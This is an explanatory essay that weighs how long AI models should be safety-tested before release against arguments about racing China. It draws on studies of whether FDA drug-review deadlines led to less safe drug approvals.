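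A sensible reviewer would keep testing a model only while another week of testing reduces expected harm by more than the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a serious accident would do 1,000 units of harm, and an untested model has a 5% chance of causing one. One week of testing cuts the chance to 3%, which reduces expected harm by 20 units. A second week cuts it to 1.8%, a further reduction of 12 units, and a third to 1.2%, a further reduction of 6. If each week of delay loses 10 units of benefit, the reviewer should stop after two weeks.

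The speed argument adds to the loss from each week of review. If a week's delay also loses 5 because a rival gains ground, the total is 15, and the reviewer should stop after one week. Someone can therefore want a shorter review because of foreign rivalry and still take accidents seriously. Whether they are right depends on whether delay really causes that additional loss.

One objection to faster review is that a needless delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release. A reviewer can end a delay on any day, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Supporters can reply that a country might not be able to recover a lost lead either.

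### Why some people want one country to lead

American politicians of both parties talk about AI as a race with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes many of them to criticise the idea. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The White House's AI Action Plan predicted that the country with the largest AI industry and user base would set the world's standards.

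While ordering the military to adopt AI, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's goals don't quite match what people want.

The argument became more prominent in September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Shortly before those calls, on 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, quotes him as saying: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's foreign ministry later dismissed the company heads' proposal as "fearmongering", according to Lee, which supports Bessent's point. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also rejected a moratorium and said AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report cited by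 Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

Most of these statements are about pausing development, which is a much bigger step than testing a finished model for a few weeks. Bessent even said AI laboratories should be accountable for what they make. Johnson's remark about self-regulation is more relevant to safety review, because self-regulation would leave developers to judge their own models.

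Some people think safety depends on which country leads. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned for years that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports that Amodei led the call for a slowdown, but only as far as the United States can slow without letting China catch up.

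A country with a long lead could also spend months on careful testing and still stay in front. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls and copying American models. It says such a lead would also help it engage Chinese experts on safety. But it is hard to know when to start being careful. If rivals keep catching up, a government that hurries whenever its lead is short may never feel free to slow down.

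People can want a particular country to lead in AI and still support rigorous safety review. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, which says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The same essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and for a government power to block dangerous releases. The two positions are consistent if rigorous testing uses up only a little of the lead.

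It is also unclear how much danger a Chinese lead would bring. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Supporters of speed may reasonably answer that nobody should wait for proof of a danger that could be irreversible, but the same reasoning applies equally to the danger of releasing a model that nobody has tested properly.

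### Is there a race worth running?

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of an AI race altogether. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they see no similar finish line in AI. They argue that a country that gets ahead gains only a temporary advantage unless it uses that advantage to conquer or disable its rival, or to threaten it with annihilation. In their view, politicians who talk about winning should say whether that is what they mean.

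They also argue that the leading country can help the country behind by moving faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through problems in a long chain of reasoning. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

Some technical leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, two fields where a few makers have stayed ahead for decades. They say those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI methods spread through published papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers.

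AI that improves itself is a harder case for Arbel and Tokson. If a model could do most of the work of building a better one, and that model could do the same, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but nobody has yet seen a laboratory run almost entirely by AI, and much of the case for speed depends on what would happen in one.

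They call an American lead "worth having" and want officials to weigh it against the risks, as they do for drugs and cars. In the example of the reviewer, they would rate the harm from lost ground well below 5 but above zero. Their point about copying also strengthens the case for testing before release, because several other companies may soon offer a dangerous ability that one company releases.

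Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that China plans to stay a year or two behind the best American models and put its own into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. If so, China is not trying to win the race that American officials describe, and a few weeks of testing in the United States would make little difference to its plan.

### If a rival copies, slowing down may slow it too

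The claim that China won't pause matters less if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. They write that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal and weaker models to distill, which means training one model on another's answers.

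There is good evidence of large-scale copying. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, says distillation lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone. It is much harder to say how much faster. *America First*, a newsletter article about whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, calls the idea plausible but speculative, with little data behind it.

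tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Suppose American and Chinese models both improve by 10 points a month, and the Chinese ones are 60 points behind. The United States then stops for three months. If all Chinese progress is home-grown, the gap falls to 30. If 6 of every 10 points come from copying, and copying stops at once, the gap falls only to 48. The true result would probably lie in between, because a country that is 60 points behind still has plenty of older American work to copy.

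A pre-release review should shrink a developer's lead less than a pause of the same length would. The developer's researchers can keep working while the testers examine the model, and foreign companies can't distill the model before they have access to it. They could still steal it, so this advantage depends on good security. The developer also loses sales while it waits, which matters more if a domestic competitor has already launched.

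The AI Futures Project doesn't think slowing down in the United States alone is enough. Lifland writes that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. This seriously limits what one country can do alone, but it matters less for a review that lasts a few weeks.

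Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally good models. The American laboratory could then spend some of its lead on safety and still keep pace. This would be harder if China pooled its computing power and the United States didn't, or if American controls on chip exports failed.

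## Do deadlines make drug review less safe?

The speed argument is easier to accept if a shorter review catches nearly as many dangers as a longer one. Deadlines clearly affect the timing of drug approvals by the FDA, the American drug regulator. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about whether deadlines also increase the number of dangerous drugs it approves, partly because the answer depends on very few drugs.

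### The bargain of 1992

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about which drugs it refused. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) introduced deadlines for reviews, and in return companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) gives the original limits as 12 months for a standard drug and six for a "priority" drug, one that treats a condition with no satisfactory treatment or clearly improves on existing drugs. In 1997 Congress cut the standard limit to 10 months.

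The FDA can meet its deadline by either approving a drug or turning the application down, and a company that is turned down can fix the problems and try again in another round of review. The FDA has to decide on time for nine drugs out of ten. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain that the staff took this seriously because the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for its reviewers, if it fell short. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*.

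The deadlines made a late decision much more damaging to the FDA than a bad approval, at least at first. Everyone could see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a bad approval might take years to appear. Once a drug was late, it no longer counted towards the year's target, so the staff had less reason to hurry.

PDUFA also added staff. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Because the extra staff and the deadlines came at the same time, a simple comparison of drugs from before and after 1992 can't isolate the effect of the deadlines. The main studies instead compare drugs that all had deadlines.

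### Deadlines move decisions

Carpenter and colleagues studied the timing of the FDA's approval of 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still waiting. The table gives their estimates relative to a common baseline, so a higher number means approval was more likely.

| Type of drug and deadline | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
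|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard until 1997, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard since 1997, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

After PDUFA, a priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month of review as in its fourth. Before PDUFA, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

The best evidence that the deadline causes the bunching is the 1997 change. When Congress moved the standard deadline from month 12 to month 10, the jump in approvals moved with it. Another cause is unlikely to have shifted approvals by exactly two months. The pattern is not exact, however. Many priority drugs were approved in month 7, just after their deadline, and the drop in approvals after the 10-month deadline was small enough to be due to chance.

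The FDA has not disputed that approvals bunch up before deadlines. In 2008 the deputy director of its drug centre, Douglas Throckmorton, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the FDA's data, only 28% of new drugs were approved in the last two months before the deadline. But that figure leaves out drugs that needed more than one round of review, so Throckmorton may have been counting approvals near the deadlines of later rounds.

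### The 2008 study

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the medical student Evan James Zucker and the professor of medicine Jerry Avorn tested whether these late approvals were less safe in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They studied drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA had approved under PDUFA, and compared the deadline approvals, meaning those in the last two months before the deadline, with the others on three problems that can follow approval.

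The most serious was a safety-based withdrawal, in which a drug leaves the market because it causes harm. They also looked for new boxed warnings, the most severe warnings on an American drug label, and for companies that had stopped selling one form of a drug, such as a particular tablet. The last is a weak sign of danger, because companies also drop products that sell badly.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of a withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number still on sale, and the odds ratio is the odds for deadline approvals divided by the odds for other drugs. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios were 5.5 for withdrawals, 4.4 for boxed warnings and 3.3 for discontinued forms, which suggested that deadline approvals were much more likely to have these problems.

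### The FDA's own count

FDA staff could not reproduce these results, and the agency published its own data. It counted 314 new drugs it had received between 1993 and 2004 and approved by the end of 2005, and listed every safety-based withdrawal and new boxed warning up to December 2007. The odds ratios below, and the row for drugs with either problem, are calculated from the FDA's counts.

| | 88 deadline approvals | 226 other approvals | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
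|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-based withdrawal | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7.4 |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 1.4 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Either | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) | 1.5 | 0.7 to 3.2 |

The odds of withdrawal are 5 to 83 among deadline approvals and 6 to 220 among the others, for an odds ratio of 2.2. The odds of a boxed warning are 10 to 78 and 19 to 207, respectively, for an odds ratio of 1.4.

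The FDA reported a p-value of 0.19 for withdrawals and 0.395 for boxed warnings. If deadline approvals were no more dangerous than other drugs, chance would produce a gap in withdrawals at least this large about 19% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%.

But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless. The confidence interval for withdrawals, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from a reduction of about a third to a sevenfold increase. That range is consistent with both the FDA's view and the original study's figure of 5.5.

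### Why eleven withdrawals settle so little

Deadline approvals made up 28% of all the drugs, so if deadlines made no difference, about 3 of the 11 withdrawn drugs would be deadline approvals. On the FDA's count, the actual number was 5, an excess of about two drugs.

Reclassifying a single drug can change the result a lot. Lotronex, a priority drug for bowel disease, had a six-month deadline but was approved after 7.4 months, so the FDA counted it outside the deadline group. But its reviewers may well have hurried to meet the deadline and just missed it. Moving Lotronex into the deadline group raises the odds ratio for withdrawals from 2.2 to 3.2.

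The data on boxed warnings have a similar problem. The FDA's list has two entries for Trovan, an antibiotic with two closely related active ingredients. Both entries are deadline approvals, with the same approval date and the same warning date. Counting them as one drug lowers the odds ratio for boxed warnings from 1.4 to 1.3.

If the true withdrawal rates were those in the FDA's table, 5.7% for deadline approvals and 2.7% for other approvals, a study of 314 drugs would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. To find it four times in five, researchers would need about 1,900 drugs, or more than 70 years of approvals at the rate in the FDA's data.

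*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* criticises withdrawals as a measure of safety because they are rare and can depend on things other than a drug's dangers. It proposes boxed warnings instead, which are more common, though the FDA's data contain only 29 of them.

### The correction

In July 2008 Carpenter published a letter correcting the original study, along with a 151-page memo and the raw data. KFF Health News reported that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch". The original study had found severe safety problems, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, in 14% of deadline approvals and 3% of other drugs. The corrected figures were 15% and 5%.

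The corrected figure for deadline approvals is almost the same as the FDA's, since 13 of 88 is 14.8%. The two sides differed mainly on the drugs approved at other times. Carpenter's 5% would be about 11 drugs out of 226, while the FDA's list has 23. Much of the argument therefore seems to be about whether roughly a dozen of those other drugs had severe safety problems.

Some of the disagreement may come from how to treat warnings that apply to a whole class of drugs. Seven of the 19 boxed warnings in the FDA's comparison group were for antidepressants or antipsychotics and came between January 2005 and September 2006, when the FDA was adding such warnings across both classes. A warning on every drug in a class is weak evidence of whether the FDA hurried its review of any one of them. But a fair rule for such warnings would also have to cover deadline approvals such as Avandia and Actos, two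 related diabetes drugs that received boxed warnings on the same day.

### The 2012 study

In a 2012 study, Carpenter and a new team used more data, covering 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They again found more problems among deadline approvals, with odds ratios of 3.27 for boxed warnings and 6.92 for withdrawals. If 5% of other drugs received a boxed warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of deadline approvals did.

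Deadline approvals also led to more safety alerts, which are letters, press releases and advisories about a drug's dangers. The result for discontinued forms was much weaker than in 2008, with the odds ratio down to 1.54 and no longer statistically significant.

Carpenter and colleagues adjusted these estimates for the disease each drug treats, how many drugs already treated that disease, whether the drug had priority review, how many drugs the company had already got approved, and the year the company applied. They also used matching, which compares each deadline approval with similar drugs and discards drugs with no good match. They report that results varied slightly between methods, but that deadline approvals did not have significantly fewer safety problems in any version of the analysis.

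The adjustments make the comparison fairer, but the study has little data to support them. The 337 drugs fell into 137 disease categories, an average of fewer than three drugs per category. The estimate for withdrawals is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. The study is therefore stronger evidence of some link than that withdrawals are seven times as likely.

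### How hurry could cause harm

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA and the company settle the label. The label tells doctors who should take a drug, at what dose, and what not to combine it with. A reviewer who runs out of time might correctly approve a useful drug but miss a dangerous interaction or allow too high a dose, and doctors who follow the label could then harm patients.

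There is some evidence that they do. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they lacked time to review and debate applications, and both staff and inspectors worried about a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the evidence in public. These meetings normally include discussion of labels, which came up at all 26 meetings on new drugs that the researchers examined from 2008 and received only brief attention at two.

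Among drugs reviewed under PDUFA, those approved just before the deadline also seemed less likely to have had a committee meeting, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether the missing meetings led to the later safety problems. Their explanation is a plausible hypothesis that fits what FDA staff said.

If this explanation is right, some of the harm could be avoided without longer reviews. The FDA could settle labels earlier or hire more people for the final weeks. Psychiatric Times quotes the 2008 study's advice to rely more on staffing and less on deadlines. The FDA began following the deadlines less strictly that spring.

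### The FDA officials' replies

Three FDA officials, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, responded to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the study contains several clear data errors and omits obvious confounding variables, factors that affect both when the FDA approves a drug and how safe it turns out to be. After they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Carpenter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

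With so few withdrawals, careful researchers can start from nearly the same drugs and disagree. Both sides also had something to defend, since the officials were judging their own agency's work and Carpenter was defending an earlier finding.

FDA officials later ran a separate test with longer follow-up. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 new drugs that companies had submitted since November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. It followed them until July 2016, so every drug had at least six and a half years of follow-up, compared with only about two years for some drugs in the FDA's earlier count.

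Eleven of the 219 drugs left the market for safety reasons, and 30 received new boxed warnings. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports that how close a drug's approval came to its deadline did not predict either outcome, and neither did the size of its clinical trials.

Priority drugs, however, were 3.51 times as likely as standard drugs to receive a new boxed warning. This doesn't prove that six-month reviews miss more problems than 10-month ones, because priority drugs may be more dangerous no matter how long the FDA examines them. They usually treat more serious conditions, for which doctors and patients accept greater risks.

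Schick, Miller and colleagues conclude that reviewers can't detect these later problems before approval and so might be unable to avoid them. That goes further than their evidence, because they tested facts that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in a trial. A reviewer with another month might investigate an odd liver result or argue with the company over the wording of a label, and neither would appear in such data.

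The result is also less contradictory than it seems, because a study with only 11 withdrawals can miss even a large effect on withdrawals. The FDA's earlier count had the same limitation.

### A broader measure of safety

One way to get more data is to count milder problems. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and counted its public safety communications as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings. Over a median of 11.7 years, they found 123 safety events affecting 71 of the medicines, or 32%, according to a BMJ blog post on the study.

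The FDA had approved 52 of the medicines, about 24%, within 60 days of the deadline. Safety events were nearly twice as frequent among them as among the others, a statistically significant difference. This is important support for Carpenter's view because it comes from a different team and many more events. But only three of the medicines left the market, so the study adds little evidence about withdrawals, the most serious problem.

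The first safety event also appeared a median of 4.2 years after approval. The newest drugs in the FDA's 2008 table had much less time than that for events to appear, which is a reason to be careful with that table.

### Surges with no deadline

Regulators also bunch their approvals when no rule requires them to. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined approval dates in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 to the mid-2010s. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals had been spread evenly over the year.

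There were smaller surges at the end of each month. The last 10 days or so of a month had 45.5% more approvals than the other 10-day periods in the United States, and 50.5% more in the other places. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but only in the United States. In Asia, they rose in the week before Lunar New Year, which did not happen in the United States or Europe.

These patterns are hard to explain by formal deadlines, which run from the date of each application and differ between countries (about 300 days for a standard drug in the United States and 210 in the European Union). Yet December is busy everywhere. An annual budget target wouldn't explain this either, because the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are finishing pending work before a natural break.

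They then counted reports of adverse effects, which doctors, patients and companies send to regulators. In both the United States and Europe, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than comparable drugs approved at other times. The gap was larger in years when regulators left an unusually large share of their approvals until December.

Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies were causing the pattern by timing their applications. A company that hoped for a hasty December review would submit a standard drug in February or a priority drug in June. But there was no surge of drugs due in December, and the higher number of adverse reports appeared only for drugs approved in December, not for those with a formal deadline that month. This makes it less likely that companies were timing their most dangerous drugs for review at the end of the year.

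They conclude from this that informal deadlines can distort approvals as much as formal ones. But they rely on Carpenter's two studies, not a test of their own, to judge whether drugs approved just before a PDUFA deadline are less safe. They acknowledge that FDA officials have challenged those studies.

The safety results are also open to doubt. A popular drug gets more reports simply because more people take it, though the December gap remained when Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this with American prescription data. A drug that treats several diseases also appears several times in their data with the same reports, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

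More worryingly, drugs that American regulators approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two-thirds more reported deaths than comparable drugs, a statistically significant difference. Regulators have no obvious reason to hurry before that holiday, and they approve no more drugs than usual then. This suggests that the method sometimes finds differences that have nothing to do with haste.

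Cohen and colleagues also estimate that rushed December reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. To get the lower figure, they start with the 77 drugs approved each December in the United States and Europe. Comparable drugs have about 1,200 adverse reports each, so 20% more for each December drug comes to roughly 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths.

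This estimate assumes that haste explains the whole 20% gap and that the drug caused the death in every such report, so it is better treated as an illustration of the possible scale of harm than as a count of deaths. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure the drugs' benefits, so they say they can't tell whether patients were worse off overall.

They suggest that a regulator could either limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months or re-examine in January the drugs it approved in the December rush. Both remedies would target hasty decisions without changing the length of most reviews.

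### Hasty reviews or difficult drugs?

Reviewers may approve a drug just before its deadline because they hurried, or because the drug was hard to judge and they needed all the time they had. A drug that is hard to judge might cause more problems later even after an unhurried review. Extra review also does not guarantee safety. Of the six withdrawn drugs on the FDA's list that were not deadline approvals, four had gone through two or three rounds of review, and one of those four, Zelnorm, took more than 29 months.

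Carpenter and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rushing from the effect of harder reviews by comparing deadline approvals with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before PDUFA introduced deadlines. The deadline approvals still did worse. This comparison is better than most, although medicine and the detection of side effects had changed between the two periods.

The 1997 change, which shortened the deadline for standard drugs from twelve months to ten, could provide another test. If rushing to meet the deadline causes safety problems, those problems should have shifted from the twelfth month to the tenth along with the approvals.

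The withdrawals on the FDA's list fit this pattern. Baycol and Raxar won approval in their twelfth month under the old deadline, and Bextra in its tenth month under the new one. No standard drug approved in month 11 or 12 under the new deadline was later withdrawn. But the pattern rests on only three drugs, and one drug with a boxed warning does not fit it. Elidel, a skin cream, won approval in its twelfth month under the new deadline and received the warning later.

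It is well established that deadlines shift the timing of decisions. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have somewhat more safety problems later. Two separate teams found this, and even the FDA's own counts lean that way. But nobody has shown convincingly that the deadlines cause those problems, and the claim that they increase withdrawals several times is based on a handful of drugs.

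## Does faster drug review cost more than it saves?

American drug reviews became more hurried near the deadline after 1992, but they also became much shorter overall, with the average falling from about 24 months in 1992 to 14 months in 2002. Shorter reviews could still be good for patients even if they let through a greater number of dangerous drugs, because useful drugs reach patients sooner. Most of the evidence suggests a modest loss of safety. A well-known estimate puts the benefits several times higher than the harm, but it depends heavily on how one values a drug.

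### The drug lag

In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug works. Some economists later argued that the requirement delayed new drugs or kept them off the American market. Critics compared the United States with other countries, especially Britain, where many drugs went on sale earlier, and called the difference the "drug lag". *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites lags of 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, 3.2 years for heart drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs.

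*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008) reports that by the late 1980s, a typical new drug took more than 12 years to get from the laboratory to FDA approval, including 2.6 years of FDA review. AIDS activists demanded faster access to treatment. The FDA responded with a fast track for AIDS drugs, and in 1988 it extended faster development to drugs for other life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it also began to approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as slower tumour growth, without waiting to see whether patients lived longer.

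The lag had some benefits. Olson cites a comparison of drug withdrawals in the United States and Britain between 1971 and 1992, which found that the FDA had delayed or kept out some risky drugs that Britain let in.

The drug lag debate resembles today's argument for speed in AI because critics cited a foreign country's faster review as evidence that review at home was too slow. They also argued that delay caused hidden harm.

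But Britain's lead did not itself hurt Americans. A heart drug that arrived three years late still worked as well, so American patients lost only the benefit of having it during those years. People who make the speed argument about AI fear that a rival will use its lead against them, or that they will never catch up. Critics of the FDA could also measure the lag by comparing launch dates, while a government can only estimate how far ahead a foreign AI laboratory is. The drug lag is therefore good evidence that slow review can do hidden harm, but it is little evidence on whether a rival's lead makes that harm much larger.

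### Do faster reviews lead to more serious reactions?

Withdrawals are too rare to provide much evidence, so some researchers count the adverse reactions that doctors and patients report to the FDA. In *The risk we bear* (2008), Olson studied serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2001. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the work, gives the main results. The 310 drugs had 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years, including 17,797 deaths. A 10-month shorter review was associated with 12% more serious reactions and 11% more deaths. For the average drug, that would be about 37 extra reports of serious reactions over two years, including about six deaths.

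Grabowski and Wang used a similar method and found no significant association between review time and serious reactions. They had expected that faster review could either raise or lower the number of serious reactions. A shorter review gives the staff less time to find problems, but the 1992 law also funded more staff, and companies were testing their drugs on more patients than before. A better-staffed FDA might find as many problems in one year as it once had in two.

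| | Olson (2008) | Grabowski and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 310 chemical drugs approved 1990–2001 | 293 chemical and biological drugs approved 1992–2002 |
| Outcome | Reactions reported in the first two years | Reactions reported each year, for the launch year and the next two |
| How many people took the drug | Estimated from a health survey | Estimated from pharmacy and hospital sales |
| Serious reactions after a review 10 months shorter | 12% more | No significant difference |

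Grabowski and Wang attribute the difference mainly to two factors missing from Olson's earlier work: how long a drug had been on sale abroad and whether it carried a boxed warning when the FDA approved it. Those omissions can't explain the disagreement with Olson's 2008 study, which included both factors and still found a link.

A more likely reason is the choice of years. Olson's sample included more drugs from before the 1992 law. Reviews averaged 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992, and under 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001. An effect of review time is easier to detect when review times differ a lot. The two studies also measured drug use differently. Surveys can miss drugs for rare diseases, while sales figures count tablets and injections, not patients.

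Grabowski and Wang's results are also closer to Olson's than they sound. In one version of their analysis, Grabowski and Wang assumed that each extra month of review has the same percentage effect. That version implies about 6% more serious reactions after a review 10 months shorter, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% fewer to 15% more, which includes Olson's 12%. For deaths, it implies a statistically significant increase of about 10%, close to Olson's 11%. Grabowski and Wang suspect that a few unusual drugs caused the result for deaths, because it disappeared when they gave less weight to differences among the longest reviews.

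Among drugs submitted after the fees began, the estimated link between review speed and serious reactions was close to zero, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be substantial in either direction.

Both studies may also understate the harm from speed if the FDA spends longer on drugs that look dangerous. Those drugs would then have long reviews and many reactions, making long reviews look less useful than they are. But the studies could overstate the harm if doctors are more likely to report reactions to novel drugs, which usually get faster reviews. Both studies adjusted for novelty, but probably not perfectly.

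The type of drug seems to matter more than the length of its review. Grabowski and Wang estimate that a priority drug has about 57 more reports of serious reactions a year than a comparable standard drug. The average for all drugs is 60 a year, so the 6% increase for a shorter review would be about four reports. They argue that the FDA often knows about these risks and accepts them. For example, it approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in under five months with a boxed warning about heart failure.

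### What a country loses by going first

When a drug goes on sale abroad first, American regulators can learn from what happens to foreign patients. Clinical trials usually involve a few thousand people at most, so they can easily miss a reaction that affects one patient in several thousand. Grabowski and Wang estimate that a drug sold abroad for 12 months before its American launch has about 20 fewer reports of serious reactions a year than one launched in the United States first.

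Olson's 2013 study of drugs approved between 1990 and 2004 also found fewer reactions among drugs with longer foreign experience. In the same study, drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. These results seem to conflict, because a drug launched first in the United States has no foreign experience.

Both results can be true because the second probably reflects which drugs companies choose to launch in the United States first. A drug that arrives five years after its foreign launch benefits from what was learned from foreign patients. A drug launched first in the United States doesn't, but its maker may have gone to the FDA first because its evidence was unusually strong. A drug that arrives a month after its foreign launch has neither advantage, and in Olson's results this kind tends to do worst.

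Olson suggests this explanation but could not observe the quality of the applications directly. Alternatively, companies might have launched their least novel, and therefore safest, drugs in the United States first, so Olson looked at novel and standard drugs separately. In both groups, the estimates imply about 40% fewer serious reactions for drugs launched first in the United States, which makes novelty an unlikely explanation.

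The risk of using new drugs first also shifted from Europe toward the United States. Olson's paper cites figures showing that first launches in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. The combined total barely changed, from 304 to 307. American patients got more drugs early and took on more of the risk, while Europeans could learn more often from the American experience. If every country approved each drug on the same day, none could learn from another's earlier experience with it.

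Approving drugs before other countries do is therefore fairly safe if a country's developers submit well-tested products, but the country gives up the chance to learn from others' mistakes. The same should be true of AI when failures are public, as they are in Choi and colleagues' model of competing firms.

### Warnings and withdrawals before and after 1992

Comparisons of drugs from before and after the 1992 law give mixed results. In a 2005 study cited by Grabowski and Wang, Berndt and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the fall in review times to the law. They found no change in the proportion of drugs later withdrawn, though withdrawals are rare.

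*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) examined both safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings among 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. Of these drugs, 114 received boxed warnings and 32 were withdrawn for safety reasons. Within 16 years of approval, 26.7% of drugs approved after the law had one of these problems, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it, a statistically significant difference.

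NCPA, an American think tank, objected to combining withdrawals with boxed warnings. A withdrawal suggests to some people that the FDA should never have approved the drug, while a boxed warning means the FDA thinks patients should still be able to get it. This is a fair point about how serious the outcomes are. But if the FDA could have found the danger before approval, a late boxed warning still means patients took the drug for years without knowing about the danger.

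Better detection is a bigger problem for the comparison. Suppose 30 of every 100 drugs have a serious hidden danger, before and after the law. If regulators eventually discover 70% of the dangers in the older drugs and 90% in the newer ones, 21 of the older drugs and 27 of the newer ones will get a warning or leave the market. That is almost exactly the difference Frank and colleagues found, even though the drugs in this example are equally dangerous. Regulators may also have become more willing to add warnings after the arthritis drug Vioxx and other well-known drugs left the market.

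Wolfe, who co-authored a study of 35 years of drug approvals, notes in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval* (2014) that eight of the 39 drugs approved in 1997 later left the market for safety reasons. Those eight account for a quarter of all the withdrawals in the study. Wolfe thinks faster review contributed, and adds that none of the eight was arguably a breakthrough. But the FDA also approved a record 92 drugs in 1996 and 1997 combined, so its staff may have been overloaded as well as hurried.

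In a 1998 survey that Wolfe helped to run, 19 of the 53 FDA medical officers who answered named a total of 27 drugs from the previous three years that they thought the agency should not have approved. The survey may overstate how common this view was, because so few officers answered and Wolfe worked for Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter drug regulation.

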